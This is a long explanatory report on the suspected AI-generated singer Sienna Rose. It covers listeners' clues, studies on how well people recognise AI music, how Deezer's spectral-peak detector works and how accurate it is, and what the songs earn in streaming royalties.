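The BBC published its count of 45 tracks a day later. On 23 January, NBC News released a video report about TikTok viewers searching the supposed singer's clips for mistakes. The network noted that the accounts were unverified and that the act had not answered requests for an interview.

Rolling Stone, the BBC and TechRadar all got their confirmation from Deezer, so their three confirmations rest on one company's test. The outlets also differed in how certain they sounded. Consequence called Sienna Rose "an AI artist" in its headline, while the BBC's headline used the word "suspicions". The Star wrote on 21 January that the matter "remains unclear", and in September RouteNote still said only "likely". The cautious wording is fairer because the operator has never confirmed anything.

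### Forty-five songs and no concerts

A clue that a singer is AI-generated is strong if such acts often show it and real singers rarely do. Nobody has published figures on how often real but private singers show the features that made people suspicious of Sienna Rose, so the comparison has to rest on known examples and ordinary studio practice.

NME called the pace of release "implausible", and very few real singers would match 45 songs in ten weeks. The composer Johan Röhr put more than 2,700 pieces on Spotify under more than 650 invented names, as the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter revealed in 2024, but most were instrumentals for background listening, which take less work than songs with lyrics and a lead vocal. A backlog of songs would explain the pace, but not why the woman on the covers changed during the same few months.

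The singer's rate of release is a clue that depends on the BBC's dates. Agustin's column for Inquirer Plus, *Sienna Rose and the AI that fooled our ears*, calls 44 tracks between 2024 and 2026 unrealistic. Over two years, that would be about one song every two and a half weeks, which a busy home producer could manage. Headphonesty also weakens its case by spreading the ten albums over "roughly two years", while Consequence says they appeared within four months.

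The lack of concerts and interviews is weaker evidence than it seems. Many people who record at home never perform, and reporters rarely ask them for interviews. An act with millions of listeners would normally get offers of both, but in mid-January Sienna Rose had been that popular for only a few weeks, hardly long enough to arrange a tour. The lack of both became stronger evidence as months passed. They also shouldn't count as separate clues, because a singer who wanted to stay anonymous would avoid both concerts and interviews.

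Spotify had many anonymous performers before AI-generated singers appeared. Michigan Public links AI-generated acts to "ghost artists", the invented names under which real musicians supply music for playlists. It also reports the journalist Liz Pelly's view that streaming services have had a transparency problem for nearly a decade. Empty biographies were therefore common on human-made music, at least in background genres.

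An interview wouldn't necessarily have settled the matter either, because written answers or a voice on the phone prove little unless a reporter has met the singer. 404 Media's *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* describes how Slime Dot, an R&B act with more than 100,000 monthly listeners, denied in GQ that it was an "AI artist", and calls GQ's decision to publish the interview credulous.

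A Reddit user quoted by IBTimes UK complained that Spotify's list of artists similar to Sienna Rose was full of AI R&B acts that had released music only in 2025. This is weak evidence that Rose is AI-generated, since the list reflects shared listeners and a real soul singer could appear there too. Agustin looked at the labels. Nostalgic Records had two other acts with almost no social media presence, which is suspicious but normal for obscure musicians. Broke had well-known human artists, including the rapper bbno$, so its name on a song is little evidence of who is singing.

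### The portraits and the videos

The early portraits on Instagram showed soft light, closed eyes and vintage microphones. Headphonesty wrote that they all had the same smoothness, "like a face never quite caught mid-expression". Real singers often have portraits this uniform because they use several pictures from one photo session and retouch them heavily. Some musicians who can't afford a photographer also generate their cover art with AI but sing the songs themselves. The matching portraits alone are therefore weak evidence that Rose was not real, but the face also changed.

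The videos had more specific faults. Viewers in NBC's report pointed to teeth that merged, hair that moved unnaturally and false numbers on clothing. iMusician noticed that the woman's mouth often opened without forming the words, that a painting on the wall changed during one clip, and that the lettering on a jersey dress made no sense. Rude Vulture's *AI Artist Goes Viral Until Fans Realize She Never Existed*, a less reliable source, also describes a necklace that looked different after a hand had covered it and a mirror that lost its black trim as the woman moved.

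AI video often goes wrong in these ways. The software produces images that look plausible from moment to moment, but it doesn't always keep objects consistent. When a hand passes over a necklace, the software has to redraw the necklace and may get it slightly wrong. Letters are difficult because a small error in shape can turn a word into nonsense.

Some of these faults also appear in real singers' videos. Poor lip-syncing is common on TikTok, and a beauty filter can distort teeth or the edge of someone's hair. But a face filter doesn't change a picture on the wall, so the changing painting and the nonsense lettering are good evidence that software made or altered the clips. They are evidence that the singer isn't real only if the operator ran the accounts, which nobody has shown.

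The videos also appeared too late to prompt the first press reports. On 14 January, The A.V. Club was still describing a singer with "no social media presence", and Rolling Stone and Consequence reached their conclusions the same day. The clips mainly convinced people on TikTok, who could see the faults for themselves.

### The hiss, the lyrics and the voice

Listeners complained of a faint hiss in the music, and the usual examples are "Under the Rain" and "Breathe Again". IBTimes UK explains that AI models usually start from white noise and remove it until music is left, a process that introduces errors. Some of the noise may remain audible. But hiss is also common in real singers' home recordings, where they may use a cheap microphone and turn up the level. Soul producers also add tape noise to make a record sound old, which would suit an act that advertises the textures of 1960s soul.

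According to The Star, Deezer research scientist Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal told the BBC that people can't hear the errors that reveal the music as AI-generated. He called them "not perceptual" but said a few mathematical operations make them easy to spot. Hearing a hiss on "Breathe Again" therefore doesn't confirm Deezer's finding, although many articles mention the two together as if listeners had heard what the software detected.

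Accounts of the drums contradict each other. The Star and TechRadar report that listeners found the beats inconsistent. Headphonesty described patterns "looping with mechanical precision", and IBTimes UK says casual listeners found the drums too uniform. They may have been describing different songs, but drums are weak evidence if both steady and unsteady beats count as signs of AI. Looped drums are also standard in R&B.

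Bland lyrics are hardly evidence that Sienna Rose is AI-generated, because human songwriters write them constantly. *Is This AI-Artist Tricking People Into Thinking She’s Real?* (Hannon, 2026) reports a more interesting complaint, about the voice. The broadcaster Gemma Cairney asked on BBC Radio 4 whether "some of the soul in soul" was missing. Lainey Gossip's possible explanation is that soul singers typically leave the tune towards the end of a song and improvise riffs around it, while Sienna Rose keeps to the melody.

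A gospel-trained singer would seldom sing this plainly for a whole album, but restraint is fairly common among singers of soft, jazz-influenced songs. Sade has built a career on it, and so has Norah Jones, one of the singers to whom critics compare Sienna Rose. AI song generators can also produce improvised-sounding riffs, so the plain delivery may reflect the operator's taste as much as the software's limits.

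Nearly all these criticisms date from after the suspicion became public. In DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025), music psychologist Sophia Omarji said that knowing a piece is AI-generated can make a listener want to "pull it apart". Sean Armor, a TikTok user quoted by Rude Vulture, had enjoyed Sienna Rose for three weeks before learning about the AI. Armor thought the vocals were good and the lyrics "really decent", and had recommended the act to a friend.

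### How well people recognise AI music

The best-known test of whether listeners can recognise AI-generated music is a survey that the pollster Ipsos ran for Deezer (2025). Between 6 and 10 October 2025, Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries: the United States, Canada, Brazil, Britain, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Participants heard three tracks, two AI-generated and one human-made, and had to say whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97% "failed".

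The announcement doesn't specify what counted as failing. The most natural reading is that people failed if they misclassified any of the three tracks. The Independent instead reported that 97% failed to pick out the human-made song.

Guessing would produce different failure rates under these two rules. Someone who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, so 87.5% of guessers would fail. Someone who guessed which of three songs was human would be right a third of the time, so 67% would fail. A failure rate of 97% is worse than guessing in both cases. If The Independent is right, almost everybody thought an AI track was the real band, which is hard to believe. The first reading is more plausible, but it still suggests these particular tracks misled people.

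On that first reading, the result is also less dramatic than the headline, "97% of people can't tell the difference". A person who judged two of the three tracks correctly would be among the 97%. If everyone who failed had done that well, participants would have judged about 68% of tracks correctly. The true figure may be far lower, but Deezer published only the share who failed.

All three samples in the test were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). One old rock recording is a narrow basis for a claim about music in general, and weak evidence about modern soul. Deezer also has an interest in the result, since it offers its detection software to other companies. Even so, Sayers (2026), in *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere*,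 was still citing the result in August 2026 as proof that only 3% of listeners can hear the difference.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative experiment in *Echoes of Humanity*. They used AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit instead of generating their own. The human songs came from independent artists in a collection gathered in 2019, before Suno existed. Each participant heard four pairs of songs, each with one AI song and one human song. For each pair, they could answer that the first, the second, both or neither was AI-generated, or that they couldn't tell.

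A fifth pair was an attention check, with the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose first line said it was not human. The researchers kept only the 308 participants who recognised the Beethoven, identified the AI song and knew none of the music in the earlier pairs.

When participants named one song in a pair as the AI one, they were right 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 53% for randomly matched songs, which is statistically no better than guessing, but 66% for songs that sounded alike and 75% for similar songs with lyrics. Having a close human comparison evidently helps. But participants named a single song in only 57% of their answers, and all the other answers were wrong, so only about a third of all answers were correct.

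People who had played an instrument for more than ten years or already knew about AI music did better, while older participants did worse. Those who explained their choices wrote mostly about voices and lyrics. Attention to vocal and technical details was associated with more correct answers, so the people who criticised Sienna Rose's singing were at least listening for the right sort of thing. However, the experiment's similar pairs included no soul or R&B.

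*Echoes of Humanity* used songs posted up to February 2025, and the software has improved since Suno's first versions. *Melody or Machine* (2025) ranked songs by realism after listeners compared them in blind pairs, using Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by wins and losses. Songs from two generators, Udio and Riffusion, ranked above songs by human composers. Newer Suno songs scored 1,014, against 902 for Suno songs from an earlier collection. Under the usual Elo formula, listeners would choose the newer song about two times in three.

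The *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that tests of whether listeners can tell generated music from human work confuse being indistinguishable with being good. It adds that untrained listeners may not know what makes a piece typical or unusual in its genre. Cairney noticed the lack of improvised riffs, but someone who rarely hears soul may not.

Recognizing AI music is harder in everyday listening than in any of these tests, where participants were concentrating and knew that some of the music might be artificial. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) notes that researchers can inform listeners about a song's source, leave them uninformed or deliberately mislead them. Spotify's users in the autumn of 2025 were uninformed at best, and the operator's biography of Rose encouraged them to imagine a real singer. Someone who heard "Into the Blue" after an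 Olivia Dean playlist had just heard a similar human voice but had no reason to compare the two.

This is why listeners and reporters relied mostly on clues outside the music. Listeners can't tell from one song that its singer has released 44 others in ten weeks or used to have a different face, but they can see much of this at a glance on an artist page. One Reddit user quoted by IBTimes UK claimed to have recognised the AI in five seconds on Apple Music, from the glossy pictures and three albums since October. Sayers, citing Forbes, similarly advises checking how fast an artist became popular, whether they existed online before the music, and whether the people in the credits are real.

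Such checks are better at exposing a fake persona than a fake voice, so the public needed Deezer's software to tell whether the suspicions about the page also applied to the recordings.

### How listeners felt when they found out

A TikTok user called itstenzndasel wrote, "I just listened to her and I am heartbroken," according to The Star. Headphonesty reports that some people compared the discovery to learning that a handwritten letter was auto-generated. Others were irritated. IBTimes UK quotes one Reddit user who thanked other users for giving them another AI artist to block, and another who wanted a disclaimer on album covers like the Parental Advisory sticker.

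Some people still liked the music. Lainey Gossip's writer was alarmed by the affair but found the songs "pretty decent", at least at first. iMusician reported that fans, and even other artists, were liking and sharing the Instagram posts weeks after Rose was exposed as AI-generated, though a few of them may not have heard the news.

Posts like these can't show how most of the audience felt, and research is divided on whether people like music less when they know AI made it. DW reports that some studies found this effect for certain kinds of music, while others, including one by the Canadian researcher Philippe Pasquier, found no bias either way. In Deezer's survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip fully AI-generated music without listening, but 66% said they would try it at least once out of curiosity, so at least 6% said both.

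Omarji told DW that she can enjoy an AI-generated piece, but that learning about the artist is a large part of listening for her. When she looks up AI acts, "they don't really have a story". Sienna Rose, however, was presented as a London singer of quiet, confessional songs, and many of the people who felt betrayed had believed that story.

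## How Deezer's software detects AI-generated songs

Neither of Deezer's two public statements about Sienna Rose covers her whole catalogue. In mid-January 2026, Deezer told Rolling Stone and the BBC that its software had flagged "many of her albums and songs". *The mysterious singer with millions of streams* (FBC News, 2026), a Fijian reprint of the BBC article, includes the same wording. Deezer later told TechRadar that "the majority of Sienna Rose's albums on Deezer" carried its AI tag.

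"Many" albums could be fewer than half, whereas "the majority" means more than half, but Deezer gave no count or list. TechRadar nevertheless wrote that Deezer had flagged "all of her content", and Lainey Gossip repeated this just before quoting Deezer's narrower statement.

Counting albums is also a poor guide to individual songs. The warning that Stereogum saw on *Honey on the Moon* read "This album includes tracks detected as AI-generated", which could be true of a record with some human-made songs. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) states that the company tags whole albums to reduce errors, but doesn't explain how many tracks the software must flag before an album gets the tag. *Honey on the Moon* also features Let Babylon Burn, an act that openly uses AI, so that warning, taken by itself, could have been about the guest.

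*Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, December 2026) reported that Sienna Rose was not labelled on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify or YouTube. This is hard to reconcile with the warnings that Stereogum and Headphonesty both saw on Deezer in January. The leaked report may have covered a later date, or artist pages and single songs, where an album tag doesn't necessarily appear. The report casts doubt on how consistently Deezer shows its labels, but a missing label doesn't mean that the software judged the songs to be human-made.

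### From a prompt to a waveform

A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, which trace the sound wave. CD-quality audio has 44,100 samples per second, so a three-minute song has nearly eight million. Keeping a melody and lyrics coherent over that many numbers is hard, so AI song generators usually compose in a much shorter code and then convert it to sound.

*AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) describes the usual design of AI music generators. Developers first train an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder compresses real music, and the decoder rebuilds it from the compressed version. Developers then train another model, often similar to the ones behind chatbots, to write new compressed sequences that fit a text prompt. When someone asks for a soft soul song, this model writes the sequence and the decoder turns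 it into a waveform.

Encodec, a decoder with a public design, lengthens its input in four stages, by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2, or 320 in total. In the version that produces 48,000 samples a second, the compressed sequence therefore has only 150 steps a second. Each step holds several numbers, but the sequence is still far easier to generate than the waveform.

The Deezer researchers decided to look for traces left by the decoder, called artefacts. Software that tried to recognise AI by musical style would have to distinguish bland AI songs from bland human ones. Every song from a generator passes through its decoder, which leaves the same artefacts whatever the genre.

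### Why enlarging leaves peaks

Any sound can be broken down into frequencies, measured in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. A recording's spectrum is a graph of how strong each frequency is. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal, Akesbi and Hennequin, explains why a decoder leaves narrow peaks at regular intervals in the spectrum.

Suppose the last stage of a decoder turns 5,512.5 values a second into 44,100 samples a second, or eight samples for each value. A common type of layer, called a deconvolution, does this by inserting seven zeros after every value and then blending neighbouring numbers with a filter.

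The simplest input is a constant signal, in which every value is 1. Adding the zeros turns it into a repeating pattern of 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which is a pulse that occurs 5,512.5 times a second. A repeating pulse contains its own frequency and the multiples of that frequency, so the spectrum has peaks at 5,512.5, 11,025, 16,537.5 and 22,050 Hz. The series stops there because a recording can't hold frequencies above half its sample rate. The signal's constant level adds a fifth peak at 0 Hz.

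In general, enlarging a signal of *f* values a second by a factor of *k* puts peaks at 0, *f*, 2*f* and so on, up to *kf*/2.

The signals inside a decoder usually have an average well away from zero, partly because many layers add a fixed number to their output. That average behaves like the row of ones, even though music itself isn't constant. Music also has most of its energy at low frequencies, and adding the zeros copies the whole spectrum, including those strong low frequencies, to each of the higher positions.

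The filter is supposed to smooth the pulse away. A filter that repeated each value eight times would remove it completely but rebuild the music crudely, and training produces something more complicated. The filters are also short, often with only three to seven adjustable numbers, so they can't suppress every peak while also rebuilding the music.

In a decoder with several stages, each stage copies the peaks left by earlier ones. Encodec ends up with 161 peaks, one every 150 Hz from 0 to 24,000 Hz. A decoder with different enlargement factors leaves peaks in different positions, so their positions can reveal which generator made a song.

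The researchers checked this by training one decoder, DAC, four times: twice on the same music collection, with different random starting values, and once on each of two other collections. The peaks appeared in the same places each time, with slightly different heights. A generator retrained on new songs will therefore leave the same pattern, but one with a redesigned decoder may not.

*MUSEBENCH* (2026) also found this regular spacing when it compared ten-second clips from JASCO, a music generator, with human music. It treated the spectrum as a signal and looked for repetition in it, which turned the faint pattern in the AI clips into a row of clear spikes.

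Suno and Udio keep their designs secret, so nobody outside the companies can confirm where the peaks in their songs come from. The Deezer researchers found a clear pattern in Suno's songs and a less clear one in Udio's, but their software could still recognise most of Udio's songs.

### Finding the peaks in a song

The published method first averages the spectrum over a whole song. Notes and words change during the song, so they average out to a smooth slope, while the decoder's peaks stay at the same frequencies and remain visible. The program then subtracts the slope and keeps only what rises above it.

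The program also ignores frequencies outside the range of about 5,000 to 16,000 Hz. Most of the melody lies below that range, and MP3 compression often removes frequencies above it. In the eightfold example, the program would detect only the peaks at 5,512.5 and 11,025 Hz.

Finally, a simple statistical model gives each frequency a weight based on how often peaks occur there in AI songs and in human ones. It adds everything up to produce a score. The model has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 20 million in a rival detector that performed about as well.

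One peak doesn't show that a song is AI-generated, because human recordings can contain one too. For example, microphones could pick up the whine of old television sets, at nearly 16,000 Hz. A human recording is much less likely to have a series of peaks in the positions that Suno's decoder produces.

The published method is one component of Deezer's commercial software, which can give significantly different results, according to *AI-Music Detection*, the notes to the code published by Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025). The research shows why detection is possible, but an outsider can't use it to reproduce Deezer's verdict on Sienna Rose.

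### Hiss and peaks

Much of the confusion about the hiss in Sienna Rose's songs comes from the BBC article. The version reprinted by FBC News says that the quirk behind the audible hiss lets Deezer flag AI songs, but it then quotes Meseguer-Brocal, who says that people can't hear the errors Deezer measures.

Hiss is noise that raises a wide range of frequencies fairly evenly, so most of it disappears when the program subtracts the slope. A decoder's peaks are narrow and stand above the frequencies on either side, so they remain. Adding tape hiss to a soul record is therefore unlikely to trigger the detector, and an AI song without hiss can still have the peaks.

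*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* notes that decoder artefacts can be heard as a hissing noise in music, and Deezer calls them "usually" inaudible. Some listeners may have heard these artefacts in "Breathe Again". But nobody has published a spectrum of the song, and an ordinary hiss would sound much the same.

### Test results

The Deezer team's first detector, published in January 2025, classified 99.8% of its test clips correctly. The researchers took 25,000 tracks in 16 genres from the Free Music Archive (FMA), a collection mostly by independent musicians, and passed each one through nine versions of the encoders and decoders used in music generators. This gave them nine imitations of every song, with the same notes and singer.

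They used matching pairs of human and AI songs so that the only useful difference was the decoder's trace. If all the human songs had been classical and all the AI songs pop, a program could have scored well by recognising classical music. The detector also recognised 99.9% of 2,500 short clips that MusicGen had composed from text prompts.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* tested the simpler, peak-based method on Suno and Udio. The program learned from songs made by some versions of these generators and then had to classify songs made by other versions.

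| Test songs | Did the training include this version? | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Human music from the FMA | – | 99.97% |
| Suno v3.5 | Yes | 100% |
| Suno v3 | No | 100% |
| Suno v2 | No | 99.90% |
| Udio 130 | Yes | 100% |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.83% |

These versions are older than Sienna Rose's known songs. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) tested detection of a newer one, Suno v5, using 5,000 AI songs and 5,000 human ones. Two of the paper's six authors work at Deezer. On unaltered recordings, about 99.9% of the songs flagged as AI-generated were AI-generated, and the reported scores imply that the detector caught about 99.7% of the AI songs. If Pex's detector was right to attribute Sienna Rose's songs to Suno, this is the most relevant published result for her.

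Deezer claims its software is 99.8% accurate. Accuracy normally counts both missed AI tracks and wrongly flagged human tracks, but in June Deezer (2026) said the figure meant that the software misses about two AI tracks in every thousand. In July it added that the software wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. Deezer's sales page, *Detect AI music*, gives the same rate as "below 0.01%". The company hasn't released the test behind these figures.

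The false-positive rates in the research papers were higher, between about 0.03% and 0.3% of human songs. The commercial tool has extra layers, so it may well do better. But Deezer has been selling it since 29 January 2026, two weeks after its first statement about Sienna Rose, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a low rate.

All of the published false positive rates also depend on the FMA, a collection researchers assembled in 2017. Its age is useful because the songs predate Suno. But many musicians now clean up or master their recordings with AI tools, some of which may rebuild the audio with their own decoders. The FMA can't show how often a detector would wrongly flag songs that a soul singer recorded with such tools in 2025.

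### Songs the software can miss

The detector's worst result in the table was on Udio 32, where it missed about six songs in ten. The researchers suspect that Udio changed its decoder between versions. Afchar and colleagues had already found that detectors trained on one family of decoders usually labeled almost all AI music from another family as human-made.

The software recognises known artefacts and treats everything else as human, so it can quickly become outdated. When Dugelay and colleagues tested a rival detector, SpecTTTra, without retraining it, its scores implied that it caught nearly every song from Suno v3.5 but fewer than a quarter of those from v5.

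In August 2025, GBH reported that Deezer's tool could detect only songs made with certain generators. Deezer says it can extend the tool to almost any other generator once it has examples, and that the tool has become better at recognising songs from unfamiliar generators. The company hasn't published a figure for that improvement.

Altering a recording can also hide the artefacts. Dugelay and colleagues found that an earlier Deezer method missed nearly all of the Suno v5 songs after one common kind of alteration. Their new version handled that alteration, but they did not test several others. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) tested detectors on recordings of real television and described reliable detection in such complex settings as an unresolved problem.

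Altering a song's audio mostly causes the detector to misclassify AI songs as human. In tests by Afchar and colleagues, it still correctly identified more than 99% of human music after every change they tried, including changes that made it miss almost all of the AI music. A flag on an altered song is therefore still good evidence that AI made it, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a person did.

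Some songs mix human and AI parts, such as a real singer over a generated backing track or a generated voice over a real band. A detector that can only label a song "AI" or "human" can't accurately describe these mixtures. Its score doesn't measure the mix either, since a score of 60% doesn't mean that AI made 60% of the song. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) tries to estimate that share directly by measuring how many of a song's separate parts, such as the vocals and drums, are AI-generated.

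Deezer describes its software as detecting "100% AI-generated music", but hasn't explained how much human work would keep a song from being flagged. Dugelay and colleagues warn that a yes-or-no label can unfairly penalise songs that combine human and AI work. They also recommend that people review the results, because a false accusation can do lasting harm to a musician's income and reputation. Deezer, by contrast, automatically stops recommending the songs its software flags.

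### How far to trust one flag

The chance that a flagged song is AI-generated depends on both the detector's accuracy and the proportion of AI-generated songs among those it checks.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 songs, and 44% of them are AI-generated, as Deezer reported for its uploads in June 2026. That makes 44,000 AI songs and 56,000 human ones. Suppose also that the software catches 98% of the AI songs, a little less than Deezer claims. The table shows the results if it wrongly flags 0.1% of the human songs, which is close to the rate in published research, or a much worse 1%.

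| | 0.1% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI songs flagged | 43,120 | 43,120 |
| Human songs flagged | 56 | 560 |
| Share of flags that are right | 99.87% | 98.72% |
| Wrong flags | 1 in 771 | 1 in 78 |

Even the worse detector's flags are right nearly 99% of the time, mainly because so many of the uploads are AI-generated. In an older catalogue where only 1% of 100,000 songs were AI-generated, it would correctly flag 980 of them and wrongly flag 990 human songs, so a flag would be slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

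A small error rate can also affect many musicians. Deezer says on its sales page that it processes more than 150,000 deliveries a day. If 56% of those are human-made, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 84 false flags a day. Deezer's claimed maximum of 0.01% would produce about eight.

The share of AI songs among all uploads is only a rough starting point for judging Sienna Rose's songs, because people had other reasons to be suspicious. If the software catches 98% of AI songs and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, an AI song is 98 times as likely to be flagged as a human one. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that "Into the Blue" was AI-generated should raise that to about 92% after a flag, or to about 99% if the false positive rate is 0.1%. A person who already knew about the three faces and the 45 tracks would presumably have started with a much higher estimate.

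### Many flags on one catalogue

Songs by one singer have a lot in common, so when software flags several of them, the chances of error can't simply be multiplied together. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human songs, the chance of five mistakes in a row is one in ten billion only if each mistake is independent of the others.

If a human singer ran every recording through the same AI noise remover, and it left peaks like Suno's, the detector could flag the whole catalogue for that one reason. If one human singer in a thousand worked like this, the chance of a human singer getting five false flags would be at least one in a thousand. The other four flags would then add almost no evidence that the singer was AI-generated beyond what the first provided.

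Flags on several songs help rule out a one-off accident, such as a damaged file or a strange sound in one song. They are much less useful for ruling out a cause that affects everything the singer records. Similarly, Deezer's practice of tagging whole albums can prevent a false label caused by one odd track, but not one caused by an error that affects every track.

The five flags that Handy reported from Pex's detector carry some weight, because results from a second company's software are better evidence than more flags from Deezer's. But both detectors may rely on the same peaks, in which case the same noise remover could cause errors in both. In January 2025, Afchar and colleagues named Pex among the companies selling detectors without publishing any research on them, and Handy's article gives no error rate for Pex's.

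Pex attributed all five songs to Suno, which is a little more informative. If the flags were random mistakes, one might expect the software to name different generators. An AI noise remover could cause a consistent error, but only if the peaks it left in the audio resembled those from Suno's decoder, so the simpler explanation is that the songs came from Suno.

Albums without a flag may still be AI-generated. If Deezer's software detects 99.8% of AI songs, it should not miss a whole Sienna Rose album by chance, but the operator may have made some albums with a generator or version that the software couldn't yet detect. The label may also have been slow to appear, which would explain why Stereogum saw one warning and Headphonesty later saw them on every album. A person may have recorded the remaining albums, but an absent label is poor evidence for that.

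### Lyrics and authorship

In the Deezer team's first experiment, all of the "synthetic" music used to train the detector was written and performed by people. The researchers had only passed it through a decoder, and the software learned to flag it. A detector of this kind identifies how the final audio was produced, so its flag doesn't show whether a person wrote the song or even sang it beforehand.

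The positions of the peaks can't rule out the theory that a real woman is behind Sienna Rose. They would be the same whether she had sung "Into the Blue" into her phone and had Suno convert the recording, as Harrison Walker says he did with "I Run", or had typed a one-line prompt.

The peaks also contain no information about the lyrics, because the decoder treats lyrics the same way whether a person or Suno wrote them. Detecting AI-written lyrics is a separate task. *Double Entendre* (Frohmann et al., 2025) describes a detector that does this from the recording. Nobody has published such a test for Sienna Rose.

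A flag can point to a generator but not to the person who used it. Millions of people can make songs with Suno, and its decoder leaves the same pattern in all their songs. Suno might be able to match "Into the Blue" to a customer's account if it keeps copies of the songs it generates, but no report mentions anyone asking the company to try.

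## What the songs earn and who bears the cost

In a mid-January 2026 article that FBC News reprinted, the BBC reported that Sienna Rose's music was earning an estimated £2,000 a week in royalties. The BBC didn't say where the estimate came from, whether it covered services other than Spotify, or whether labels still had to take their share.

Other outlets published very different figures. Geo News, drawing on the Daily Mail, reported £2,000 a day. The Post Millennial's *Fake AI singer on Spotify has nearly 3 MILLION listeners*, drawing on Metro, gave "over $2,500 per day", nearly the same amount. IT-Online, a South African site, wrote "$2 000 per week from downloads", which changes the currency and the source of the money.

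The daily figure looks like a misreading of the BBC's article, but it may predate it. The Post Millennial gave the act 2.7 million monthly listeners, the number Consequence had reported three days before the BBC's article. The daily figure and the BBC's figure could be separate guesses.

### Testing the estimates

The BBC's estimate of £2,000 a week equates to roughly 670,000 streams a week at about £0.003 each. With 2.7 million monthly listeners, the act had at least 2.7 million plays in four weeks, or 675,000 a week, leaving aside any too short to earn money. The estimate is therefore about what the act would earn if each listener streamed only one song, once, in those four weeks.

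Most listeners presumably played more than that. Based on a later count by Inquirer Plus, "Into the Blue" alone may have gained about 750,000 plays a week in the second half of January. Handy reported on 29 January that the act's releases had more than 20 million streams, an average of over a million a week since late September. The first weeks must have been well below that average.

The daily figure of £2,000 seems too high. Earning that much would take about 4.7 million streams a week, or nearly 19 million in four weeks, leaving hardly any of Handy's 20 million for the previous three months. Handy's total is a rounded minimum, so £2,000 is possible on the busiest days, but several thousand pounds a week is a better guess for January as a whole.

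The income can't have lasted at that level. RouteNote found 438,000 monthly listeners in September. If each played one song a month, that would be about 110,000 streams a week, worth about £330.

### What "Into the Blue" earned

Spotify doesn't pay a fixed price per stream. The usual figures are averages found by dividing total payments by total streams. Spotify says the result varies with the listener's country and subscription, and that paying subscribers add more to the royalty pool than listeners on the free version with ads.

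*Spotify Announce Record-Breaking Royalty Payouts in 2026 Loud & Clear Report* (Moderelli, 2026) puts Spotify's payout at roughly $0.003 to $0.005 per stream and Apple Music's at $0.006 to $0.007. Musicians' own figures are near the lower end. *Global pop star says she can’t afford to take a week off* (Berger, 2025) quotes the singer Sevdaliza's average of $2,500 per million streams, or $0.0025 per stream. Duetti, a company that invests in song catalogues, calculated that independent artists earned $3.41 per thousand streams, or about $0.0034 per stream, across all services in 2024 (LaPierre, 2025, *Indie Artists Made $3.41 Per 1,000 Streams in 2024, Report Finds*).

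| Payment per 1,000 streams | Where the rate comes from | Five million plays |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | Sevdaliza, in Berger | $12,500 |
| $3.00 | Low end for Spotify, in Moderelli | $15,000 |
| $3.41 | Duetti's average for all services, in LaPierre | $17,050 |
| $4.00 | Kapwing's average for Spotify | $20,000 |
| $5.00 | High end for Spotify, in Moderelli | $25,000 |

The first five million plays of the act's biggest song were therefore worth between £9,000 and £19,000, at the exchange rate the BBC used. The figure may be towards the top of that range if many of the plays came from the United States, where the songs were in the viral chart and subscriptions are expensive.

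Several companies take a share before the operator gets anything. Spotify first subtracts taxes, card fees and sales commissions from the money it collects, according to its support page. It pays out about two-thirds of its music revenue, with four-fifths of that payout going to recordings and one-fifth to songwriting. The per-stream averages already exclude Spotify's share.

The recording money then goes to the label or distributor that delivered the song. Under a plain distribution deal, the artist keeps nearly everything after fees. Some labels split the income equally with the artist, while a traditional label takes most of it. If the recording of "Into the Blue" earned $20,000, the operator could have received nearly all of that, $10,000, or less. Nobody has published the terms of any deal between the operator and Broke. The songwriting money goes separately, and only to registered writers,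 so an unregistered operator could miss it.

Many of the act's other songs may have earned little. Since April 2024, Spotify has paid recording royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. The company introduced the rule partly to stop people from collecting tiny payments on huge numbers of tracks. An operator who releases 45 songs can still profit from the few that become popular, and loses almost nothing on the rest.

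### How one act affects everyone else's pay

Spotify and most of its competitors pay pro-rata royalties. All the money for a month goes into a pool, and each recording's share of the pool equals its share of all streams. Spotify does this separately for each country.

Suppose a small country's pool contains £3,000 for a month, and its listeners play one million songs, so each play is worth £0.003. Three singers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, get 500,000, 300,000 and 200,000 of the plays. Then an AI-generated act gets 50,000 plays. How much the others lose depends on whether people listen to more music or play the new act instead of somebody else.

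| Performer | Before the AI act | People listen more | The plays replace some of Cleo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £1,500 | £1,428.57 | £1,500 |
| Ben | £900 | £857.14 | £900 |
| Cleo | £600 | £571.43 | £450 |
| AI act | – | £142.86 | £150 |

If people listen more, the same pool is divided among 1,050,000 plays, so each play earns about 5% less and every existing artist loses that share of their income. If the new plays replace Cleo's, the rate per play doesn't change and Cleo alone loses money, a quarter of her income. A new human singer would have the same effect. Spotify pays out £3,000 either way, so it has no direct financial reason to care who gets it.

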